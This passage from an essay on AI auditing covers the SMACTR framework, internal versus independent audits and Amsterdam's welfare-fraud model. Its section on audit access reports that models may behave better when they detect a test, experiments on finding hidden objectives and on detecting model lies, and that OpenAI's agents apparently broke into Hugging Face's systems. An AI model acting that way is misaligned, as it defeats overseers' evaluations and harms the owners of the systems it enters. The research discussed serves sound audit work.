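| A thief obtains the booth's stored face images | Privacy | Low | High | Mid |
| The screening tool misses a child in danger | Safety and non-maleficence | Mid | High | High |

A missed smile is a minor harm, since the customer waits, tries again or leaves without a photograph. But it is likely for the smaller group, since it happens to one in five of them. The risk endangers the principle of justice, fairness and non-discrimination because the camera fails much more often for one group. Raji and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their imaginary booth. They also find that both products put privacy at risk, because one handles data about children and the other handles faces, which can identify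 people.

The rating depends on the choice of denominator, which Raji et al. do not discuss. If the auditors divided the smaller group's 100 missed smiles by all 10,000 customers, the likelihood would be 1 per cent and the risk would drop to the bottom of the chart. The size of the group is the better denominator for a question of fairness, because the principle concerns how the booth treats the group's members.

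Adversarial tests are also a poor source for the likelihood column, because the auditor picks inputs that seem likely to cause trouble. If 30 of 50 hand-picked photographs cause errors, the camera will not necessarily fail 60 per cent of customers. If none of them causes an error, the auditor may have picked badly. Counting errors among ordinary users gives a better estimate.

### Reflection and the launch decision

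In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the test results with the expectations they set in the scoping stage. They complete the risk analysis and name the principles that a launch would endanger. Raji and colleagues ask them to allow for differences between how designers imagine the product will be used and how people will actually use it. Customers may not resemble the people in the training data, and some users will use the product for purposes nobody intended. For example, a designer may expect a call screener to treat the risk score as one piece of advice, but a screener with forty calls waiting may simply follow it.

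The auditors and engineers then write a mitigation plan together. It lists the risks and failed tests that the engineers can address, either before launch or in a later version. The goal is to reduce each risk as far as reasonably practicable, a standard from safety engineering.

The auditors also assemble the algorithmic design history file, which contains or points to all the documents from the audit and the product's development. Someone could later use it to reconstruct why the team made its main decisions. The file should also contain the evidence that the product's benefits outweigh its risks. The auditors use the file to write a summary report in which they assess the product against the company's principles.

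Managers decide whether to launch after the audit. They can draw on the auditors' findings, but the framework gives the auditors no veto. Some evidence suggests that managers do consider such findings. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, a study of models that help hospitals plan care for seriously ill patients, 90 per cent of the decision makers said that results such as accuracy by subgroup affected whether they would switch a model on. They were describing their own decisions, however, and might act differently under commercial pressure.

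Company X can go ahead with the photo booth after some changes. The engineers could correct the datasheet and then retrain the model with more pictures of people who are underrepresented in CelebA. The company could treat a smile as a popular pose and drop any suggestion that it reveals happiness. The smile trigger would be off by default, and customers would give permission on the screen before the camera used it. The company would also explain at the booth how it stores face data. Turning the trigger off by default may be the most useful change, because it also helps customers who do not want to smile.

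The child-abuse tool has a worse outcome. Raji and colleagues write that the project "may be stalled or even cancelled" while the company further examines the ethics of the idea and whether its team could carry out the mitigation plan. They report no test result that leads to this outcome. Company X already knew the stakes in the scoping stage, so it could have stopped then and skipped the later stages.

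Raji and colleagues also leave out what would happen without the tool. Call screeners would go on judging cases unaided, and they make mistakes too. *The medical algorithmic audit* does ask auditors to weigh the harm of suddenly withdrawing a system against the harm of keeping it, and notes that hospitals rarely monitor how accurate their human experts are. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a tool makes fewer errors than the experts do.

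### An audit of a real model

Company X and its clients are imaginary, but a group in Australia has applied a modified version of SMACTR to a real model. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) examined, before any hospital used it, a model they had developed to find hip fractures on x-rays and trained on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. On a test set of 400 x-rays, half of them with fractures, the model outperformed every doctor in the study and was wrong on ten (2.5 per cent).

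The researchers first defined what the model was for and how it would fit into hospital care, where a positive result would lead to admission and, if necessary, more scans. In the FMEA, they scored severity and likelihood from 1 to 4. They left out the usual score for detection, which would have been the same for nearly every failure because hospital staff could not easily have noticed most of them.

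They then checked groups they had chosen in advance, by age, sex and type of fracture, and found nothing obviously wrong. They had no data on race or ethnicity. The important finding came from a simpler exercise, in which a radiologist looked at every mistake the model had made and noticed that abnormal bones, such as those deformed by Paget's disease, kept appearing. The researchers went back through the 400 x-rays and found six with abnormal bones, three of which the model had misread. These six x-rays made up 1.5 per cent of the test set and accounted for 30 per cent of the errors.

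Six cases are far too few to measure an error rate, since three mistakes in six are compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 88 per cent. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept this and say their audit was meant to find possible dangers, which a larger study could then confirm. The proposal that the hospital monitor such cases, and stop using the model on deformed hips if the problem proves real, was proportionate.

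The audit also found that the model missed a fracture in which the broken bone had moved well out of place, a mistake a doctor would be unlikely to make. The researchers suspect that the pieces happened to line up in a curve like the one the model uses to identify a healthy hip, though they admit that one case is weak evidence.

A separate test in the same study revealed a more serious obstacle to using the model elsewhere. On 81 x-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California, the share of fractures it caught fell from 95.5 to 75 per cent. The model could still tell fractured hips from healthy ones almost as well as before, but its cut-off score for reporting a fracture, which suited Adelaide, was too high for Stanford. With a much lower cut-off, it caught 97 per cent of the fractures and wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of the healthy hips. A company that relied on an audit in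 Adelaide alone would not have known about this problem.

The hip-fracture audit is close to a full use of SMACTR on a real system, but it has one large omission. The medical version replaces the ethical review and the social impact assessment with statements of the model's intended use and intended impact, on the grounds that medical AI projects share the aim of better and fairer health care. That is reasonable for a tool that finds broken hips, but it means the audit did not test the part of SMACTR in which a company asks whether a product should exist. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who carried out the audit, had also helped to develop the model and write the modified procedure. She and her colleagues still published the model's failures and the full FMEA, but the study had no funder, and a company about to launch a product would have had more to lose from publishing such failures.

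Other researchers have tried the framework too. *Auditing Algorithms* (2020), a thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, applied it to the Dutch language model RobBERT as an example. Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies use SMACTR, because internal auditors report mainly to their colleagues. But parts of it have come into use. When Raji and colleagues presented their paper in 2020, VentureBeat reported that Google Cloud was already using model cards for some of its models.

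### How large a gap is acceptable

Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how nearly equal the results for different groups must be before a product can launch, but they do not answer the question. In safety engineering, a company usually sets a level below which it considers a risk tolerable. Raji and colleagues suggest that people could develop similar standards for ethics, though they call this challenging.

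The photo booth example shows how hard it would be to borrow a standard from elsewhere. The camera catches 80 per cent of smiles in the smaller group and 96 per cent in the larger one. The first rate is 83 per cent of the second, so the booth passes the 80 per cent test that American employers often use. But the booth misses 20 per cent of smiles in the smaller group and 4 per cent in the larger one, a fivefold difference that few people would consider a pass.

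*The medical algorithmic audit* proposes hard-stop thresholds, which are common for medical devices, as a partial answer. The people affected agree in advance on a minimum level of performance, and the hospital stops using the system immediately if it falls below that level. This spares staff an argument during a crisis and makes it harder for the hospital to lower its standards once it depends on the system. The minimum can cover fairness as well as accuracy, but someone still has to choose the number. The risk priority number from the FMEA cannot supply it, because it only ranks risks against one another and does not show that any of them is small enough to accept.

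### Products that change after the audit

Raji and colleagues designed SMACTR around a launch, so its file describes the product as it was at the time of the audit. They recommend further adversarial tests after launch but set no schedule. These limits matter more for products that developers update every few weeks and for AI agents, which act on their own.

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) compares several frameworks by how well they would support continuous checks on AI agents. It rates SMACTR's audit procedure as relatively mature but gives the framework a low score for operations, because its evidence consists mainly of documents. TAIP itself proposes continuous checks, so its criteria favour that approach. The criticism is still fair, since a model card cannot be used to detect when a model starts to behave differently.

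Hospitals could supplement SMACTR with statistical process control, a method from manufacturing. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes a proposal to apply it to AI. Staff would track a model's inputs and outputs and establish a normal range for each. A value outside its range would prompt an investigation. Hospitals could use the FMEA to decide what to track.

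### Auditors who share the company's interests

Raji and colleagues worry that audits could become "simply acts of reputation management" because internal auditors have a conflict of interest. A poor audit can then lend credibility to an inadequate system, which *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, calls audit washing.

A company that adopts SMACTR has many opportunities to weaken its own audit. It writes the principles, picks the reviewers and chooses which products to audit, and its managers make the final decision. It may also use a lighter version of the procedure. These choices can weaken the audit even when the company makes them honestly. For example, a busy company may believe that its riskiest product needs only the lighter version.

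Raji and colleagues' first defence is the fixed procedure. If everyone knows which documents an audit requires, a company cannot quietly leave out the inconvenient ones. But the auditors still choose the groups, test inputs and severity ratings, and a single choice of denominator can change the photo booth's rating. In *Feeling fixes* (2022), researchers audited a facial recognition dataset and studied their own experience of doing so. They found serious injustices in the data and found that their emotions were closely connected with the process of discovery. This fits Raji and colleagues' position that an audit cannot offer a "view from nowhere".

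Raji et al. claim too much when they call their procedure "validated", because their paper reports no audit of a real product. Its worked example for the photo booth includes templates for most of the documents but omits the test results, the interview transcripts, the design history file and the summary report. The example does not show whether two teams of auditors would reach the same verdict on the same product.

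The document trail is a stronger defence. An auditor who knows that outsiders may read the file has a reason to be careful, and a regulator who obtains it can check the company's reasoning. But SMACTR does not require a company to show anyone the file. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) illustrates how a lack of access limits outsiders. It examined the social network X with only part of its code and no engineers to question, and ended up with an inventory of dead ends. The paper compares this inventory to what SMACTR's mapping and artifact collection stages would produce without the company's cooperation.

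Outsiders may need less access than Raji and colleagues assume, at least for some kinds of audit. *The medical algorithmic audit* considers access to the full training data a low priority, because a model's errors on that data often have little to do with its errors in use. It argues that running new cases through a model gives an auditor most of the benefit of seeing its code and parameters. On this view, a hospital could do much of the testing itself if the developer provided a datasheet and a way to submit x-rays. The auditor of X faced a different task, because a social network's effects depend on settings and data that outsiders cannot reproduce.

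Finally, Raji and colleagues reply that an internal audit should be only one check among several. This is their most convincing answer, but it limits what they can claim for SMACTR. They cite evidence that internal audits control risk effectively in finance, aviation, food, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. Companies in those industries also answer to regulators, so this evidence does not show how well internal audits would work in an industry without regulators.

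## How a deployer's own audit differs from an independent body's

If an internal audit is one of several checks, its value depends partly on what commissioned and independent audits add. The table shows how the three usually compare, though a law or contract can change almost any entry.

| | Internal audit | Commissioned audit | Independent oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | The organisation, often from its own principles | The client and the auditor, unless a law or standard does | The legislature, or the body itself within its mandate |
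| Who selects and pays the auditor | The organisation's managers | The auditee | The state, from a separate budget |
| Access | Potentially everything, including staff and drafts | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law allows |
| Timing | Any stage, including before launch | Whenever the client orders it or a law requires it | Mostly after launch |
| Publication | Rare | Usually the client's decision | Usual, sometimes with parts removed |
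| Power to compel a remedy | None beyond what managers grant | None, though the auditor can refuse to sign | A regulator can often give orders, but an audit office can usually only recommend |
| Who answers for a wrong conclusion | The organisation's managers | The auditor, to the client and to any licensing body | The body, to the legislature or the courts |

Internal auditors see the most and can act earliest, but their managers control their pay and decide whether to fix the problems they find. An oversight body can publish an unwelcome finding without losing its income. However, Diakopoulos notes that outsiders can audit a system before launch only if the developer invites them or a law requires it. A commissioned auditor can have the weaknesses of both, because it sees less than an employee would and its client can hire someone else next year.

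The last row is the least settled for AI. When an auditor passes a system that later harms people, the organisation that used the system must still answer for the harm, but the auditor may face few consequences. A financial auditor can lose their licence, but AI auditing has no general licence, so a careless firm mainly risks its reputation and a dispute with its client.

### The case for internal auditors

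Raji and colleagues defend internal audit mainly on grounds of access and timing. The number of systems is another argument for it. Nicholas Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) cites an official inventory in which American federal agencies list 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". No outside body could examine all of these before launch and again after every update. An agency's own auditors could at least check each system briefly and refer the worrying ones to someone else.

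Internal auditors also pose less risk to trade secrets and personal data. Companies resist giving outsiders access because they fear exposing both, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) show in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that this fear has some basis. Even with black-box access, people have worked out hidden characteristics of a model, extracted parts of its training data and used its answers to train a competing model. An employee who already works with the model adds little to these risks.

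Internal audits may also produce more honest findings than their critics expect, because they serve a different purpose from certification. Verma and colleagues describe them as a way to improve a product step by step, check that it complies with the law and avoid damage to the company's reputation. A manager who wants to know whether a model works has reason to welcome bad news before launch, when repairs are cheap. A client who needs a certificate to satisfy a regulator may not care what else the auditor finds. Engineers may also admit to a colleague a doubtful decision that they would hide from an official who could fine the company.

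That candour depends partly on keeping the report private, but this privacy is also the main weakness of internal audits. Verma and colleagues observe that outsiders seldom see the results and so have little reason to trust them. If a company begins publishing its internal audits or citing them in court, its managers have the same interest in a favourable report as any other client.

According to Diakopoulos, the value of an internal audit for accountability depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it. A company can strengthen that unit by having it report to the board and letting it open any project's files, which puts it in a much better position than a product team reviewing its own work. But the company still sets the unit's budget and can cut it.

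### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence that payment affects an auditor's honesty comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since an auditor needed a certificate, could lose it for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

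Even so, the system worked badly, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely read them.

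The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Nothing changed for 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers assigned an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose, and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

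Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system and found that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. Under the new system, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a reduction of about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen it. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

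The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 28 per cent, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre to which the four economists belong. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so that neither the regulator nor the auditor has a choice.

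The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of this was due to payment. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors were not assigned at random. A law that changed only who pays the auditor would adopt just one part of the system that the experiment tested.

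The diagnosis probably applies to AI audits too. A company that buys an audit to satisfy a regulator has the same reason as a factory to look for a cheap and lenient auditor, and an AI audit that costs less than the necessary tests should be just as suspect. The remedy is harder to apply. A second team can return to the same chimney ten days later and check its emissions against the same numerical limit, but to repeat an AI audit it would need the same model version, data and metric. Two honest auditors of the bank's lending model could reach opposite verdicts by choosing different metrics. Repeat checks would suit a narrow calculation such as an impact ratio much better than a judgement about whether a product should exist.

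Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all qualified to do much the same work. If only three firms could examine a very advanced model, a regulator could not assign auditors at random, and all three might already have contracts with the model's developer. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The experiment compared two ways of hiring private auditors. It did not test employees or public officials, so it is weak evidence about companies that audit themselves to find their own mistakes.

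### What outsiders can find with little access

The auditors in Gujarat could enter the plants. Outsiders with no such right have also changed AI products. The most famous example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which audited services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified a face as male or female, and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru used the services as any software developer could, and chose both the targets and the criteria themselves.

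*Gender Shades* tested gender classification services from Microsoft, Face++ and IBM in April and May 2017. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by gender and skin type. Overall error rates were 6.3 per cent for Microsoft, 10 per cent for Face++ and 12.1 per cent for IBM. For darker-skinned women, the rates were 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 per cent. For lighter-skinned men, no company's rate exceeded 0.8 per cent.

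The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later. All three companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17 per cent at IBM. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4 per cent at Amazon and 22.5 per cent at Kairos.

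The contrast suggests that public naming put pressure on the first three companies. It doesn't prove this, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too. The first three could also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph. They didn't have the researchers' collection, but the first paper described it well enough for them to build a similar one.

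IBM's own version of the audit shows why it matters who sets the criteria. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 17 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini found, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. That figure might interest a customer who planned to discard the rest, but it would have been badly misleading for one who used every answer.

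The outside researchers succeeded because the companies sold access to anyone and the audit question concerned only the services' answers. They could not establish why the services failed, since the companies had not described their training data. Their only power over the companies was publicity, which works best on a well-known company whose competitors are eager to look better.

### How much access an audit needs

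In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. In Diakopoulos's summary of their case, an auditor can examine more with white-box access and with outside-the-box information, such as the training data. An auditor who tries 10,000 inputs and finds no failure could still have missed a rare one, and a model that detects a test might behave better than usual.

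Experiments give this argument some support. In one that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team that had a model's parameters and training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in it, while a team with black-box access did not. In another, methods that detected deception from a model's internals did only slightly better than methods that used its outputs.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the debate about access neglects an auditor's other resources. In a November 2026 paper, they simulated three kinds of audit and varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how much data the auditor could collect and how large a neural network the auditor could use to analyse that data.

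The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups in a model's average predictions, like the difference in approval rates at the bank. Seeing inside the model reduced the typical error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking the model more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditor's network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so a regulator that wants to measure this kind of discrimination should ask for data before parameters.

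The second task was to catch a developer who cheats. The simulated developer sometimes answered a question with the model's response to a different one, to show the auditor a more convenient result. An auditor who saw only the final yes or no did no better than guessing, scoring 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More questions and more computing power did not help. When the auditor could also see the model's internal calculations, the score rose to about 0.7 on average.

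The third task was to detect lies by four language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, the auditor scored 0.90. With only 100 transcripts but access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92, so the access made up for having far less data. With both the larger data set and the internal layer, it scored 0.98. However, the detectors had learned mainly from lies that the models were instructed to tell. On other kinds of lies, the average score of the best-equipped auditors fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds extra access made the results worse.

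These results come from simulations, and the first two tasks used small models with five inputs each. Better methods might also get more out of the same resources. A regulator therefore cannot use the numbers to decide how much access to demand, but they show that the access needed depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

The second task matters most when choosing between internal and independent auditors. An outsider who distrusts the company needs to see more than its final answers; otherwise the company can deceive them at will. An internal auditor can see more, but works for the organisation that may be cheating. A law that gave an independent body access to the internals would address both problems, but it could expose the company's secrets.

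Access can also come with restrictions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI allowed one outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

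### Passing an audit that assesses little

Access and independence help little if the audit criteria are weak. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which American forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA from crime scenes. The software calculates how much more probable the evidence is if a sample contains a suspect's DNA than if it does not. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases, so these are largely deployers' own audits.

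The standard ASB 018, published in 2020, sets out what such an audit must include. The researchers compared it with five audit reports on STRmix, one of the two leading programs. They concluded that all five could pass, even though three were older than the standard and only one claimed to comply with it. The standard is unlikely to improve laboratories' work if they can meet it without changing anything.

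The weaknesses are easiest to see in the treatment of human error. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can spoil the result. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. Two other laboratories avoided the problem by giving the software the true number, which nobody would know in a real case. The standard allows this because it calls for accuracy tests and an evaluation of the user's inputs separately, and never requires a laboratory to measure how the inputs affect accuracy.

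The laboratories also did not state in advance what result would count as a failure. The Maryland State Police found that the software wrongly excluded up to 16 per cent of people whose DNA was in the sample, and concluded that it had performed "as expected". The main purpose of such an audit is to find out which samples the software can analyse reliably. No laboratory in the five audits used the failures it found to rule out any type of sample.

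In two federal cases, judges excluded results from such software because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. If a laboratory sets no limits, a defence lawyer has no similar basis for challenging the results. In another case, the court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence. A judge who relies on a weak audit in this way may trust results that nobody has properly checked.

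Audit washing can happen this way without anyone lying. The laboratories did real tests and published their reports, which is more than most did. STRmix's developers say that 91 American laboratories use the program, but the public repository held only these five reports. However, ASB 018 requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates, and a laboratory can do both with hardly any testing.

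The study has its own limits. Where the standard was ambiguous, the researchers chose the most permissive reading, and a stricter assessor might have failed some of the audits. Two of the five researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve software like STRmix, which gives them expertise but also a professional interest in the dispute. The study shows that the audits leave important questions about STRmix open, but it does not show that STRmix is unreliable.

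An independent auditor would have solved only part of the problem. Some of the reports carry the copyright of the organisation behind STRmix, which suggests that the developers did some of the laboratories' testing. An independent auditor would have prevented that, but could still have passed the same laboratories by applying ASB 018 as written. The researchers therefore want the people who write such standards to set a minimum for testing, require laboratories to state what counts as acceptable, and consult defence lawyers as well as the laboratories.

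### Layers of oversight for public agencies

A public agency can use several kinds of auditor. Its project team can test a system, an internal audit unit can check the team's work, and an inspector general, together with a national audit office or regulator, can check the agency. Caputo proposes such an arrangement for the American federal government in a paper first posted in February 2026. It remains a proposal, but it shows what each layer could contribute.

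If an agency uses a model to recommend which claims for disability benefits to refuse, Caputo wants the project team to keep a "Model and System Dossier", which resembles the design history file in SMACTR. It would record the training data, the error rates for different groups, the results of adversarial tests, every later change and the officials responsible. Unlike a company's file, it would become part of the official record that a court can review when someone challenges the agency's decision.

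The internal audit unit would decide what the dossier must contain and check whether the team had complied. Caputo calls such units "necessary but not sufficient", because they may lack independence or share the blind spots of the people they audit. If the model had been trained on claims made before the pandemic, it might misjudge applicants with long Covid. An internal auditor could spot this early, but might not think to check if everyone at the agency assumed that old claims were a good guide to new ones.

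An inspector general works inside an American agency but reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Caputo proposes that inspectors general investigate failures and judge whether the internal audits were adequate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, could examine the same problem from outside the agency and compare several agencies. Both would need more technical staff. Caputo also proposes a central office, possibly within the White House budget office, to review the systems that most affect people's lives. In other countries, a data protection authority or an equality regulator may provide the external review, often with the power to order changes.

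Finally, Caputo suggests that judges should presume the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency followed the audit rules and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed. The presumption would reward agencies for careful audits, but it would also give legal force to weak ones, as the DNA cases illustrate. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how strict the audit rules are. Caputo also accepts that it will fail if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, since the dossier would then just be more paperwork.

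More layers do not help if they all rely on the same evidence. An agency's contract for a model may not let anyone in government inspect it, so Caputo wants agencies to insist on audit rights before they sign. A false entry in the dossier could also pass through every layer, just as a design checklist would not have caught the reversed skin-tone figures in the photo booth's datasheet. At least one outside auditor should therefore repeat some of the tests. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings, but the auditors did not know in advance which ones.

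## Welfare-fraud models in Amsterdam and Rotterdam

Amsterdam and Rotterdam each built a model to help choose which people on welfare their officials should investigate. Amsterdam's own staff did most of the checking of its model, and the city dropped it in 2023 after a short pilot. Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021, and the city's independent audit office criticised it in 2021. The two cases are hard to compare directly because Amsterdam started later and knew what had gone wrong elsewhere. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how it emerged in 2019 that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in the childcare benefits system. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

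### What Smart Check was for

The Amsterdam article comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The technical findings are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and passes it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. Officials would still investigate the flagged applications and make the final decision.

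The city set out its principles in *Researchworthiness*, its public entry on the model in the national Algorithm Register. It named equal treatment, effectiveness and proportionality, each defined by comparison with the caseworkers. The model should treat groups more equally than they did, be better at picking out applications that needed a closer look, and cause fewer needless investigations. The city forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. The developers also carried out data protection and human rights assessments, and drew on a framework from the Netherlands Court of Audit.

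Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies, such as postcodes, that might reveal a person's ethnic group. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

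The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" left room for subjective judgement, so the model could learn the prejudices of earlier officials. The past cases were also unrepresentative. More than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

### The city's definition of fairness

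Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model, before any correction:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

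The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the fourth. Amsterdam chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear the same amount of that harm. It rejected the fourth because it thought that measure reflected the efficiency of the model's predictions more than the model's effect on vulnerable groups.

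The choice is reasonable, but it understates the gap for applicants who have done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants were 29 per cent worse off on the city's measure and 70 per cent worse off on the third. The figures imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch ones were not worth investigating. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7 per cent, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a blameless Dutch applicant.

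### The first test and the correction

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30 per cent more often than Dutch nationals, and men 14 per cent more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

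The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's bias.

The team then reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom were worth investigating, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom were. A model trained on these data will tend to give higher scores for anything that non-Western applicants have in common, even if nationality isn't one of its inputs. The engineers can count each of the 60 as five sixths of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as one and a quarter, so that both sets add up to 50. If they do the reverse for the Western applicants, nationality no longer predicts whether an applicant in the data was worth investigating.

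In Amsterdam, the correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants and made the model look considerably fairer than the caseworkers. In internal tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate. But the team had corrected only for nationality and the city had not looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that they fared even worse after the correction. The gap on the fourth measure in the table also grew, as expected when groups differ in how often their applications need investigating.

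Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in writing that a model could treat migrants as a whole fairly and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

Between June and August 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also failed the other two criteria, because it led to more investigations than before and the chance that a flagged application deserved one had hardly changed. The comparison with caseworkers relies on earlier figures because the model replaced their screening during the pilot.

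Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. In the training data, half the cases were worth investigating, so a cut-off that suited those data was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the cut-off would probably have reduced the extra investigations. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain, and nobody has established its cause.

One possibility is that the applicants changed. Imagine a model that wrongly flags some honest people because they have moved often ("movers") and others because their savings fluctuate ("savers"). In the test data, groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. Group A includes 200 honest movers and 100 honest savers, and group B includes 100 honest movers and 200 honest savers. Nobody is in both categories. The original model wrongly flags 50 per cent of the honest movers and 10 per cent of the honest savers.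 The engineers adjust it until it wrongly flags 30 per cent of each. By the time of the pilot, the number of honest movers in group A has fallen to 100, and the number of honest savers in group B has risen to 300.

| Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, test data | 110 | 70 |
| Corrected model, test data | 90 | 90 |
| Corrected model, live applications | 60 | 120 |

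The last two rows describe the same model. It passed the test because the two kinds of error happened to balance in one set of applicants, but they no longer balanced in the next.

Chance may also have affected the Amsterdam results. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 men and 800 women, the model might wrongly flag 80 men and 98 women, or about 22 per cent more women. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 15 per cent of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, that probability would be about 3 per cent. A short pilot can therefore give a false alarm or miss a real bias unless the team works out beforehand how many applications it needs.

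### Consultants and welfare recipients

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which it paid €35,000. All three approved the project. The city also lists Sennay Ghebreab's laboratory at the University of Amsterdam among those it consulted. Ghebreab points out that a model trained on past investigations will reproduce past bias.

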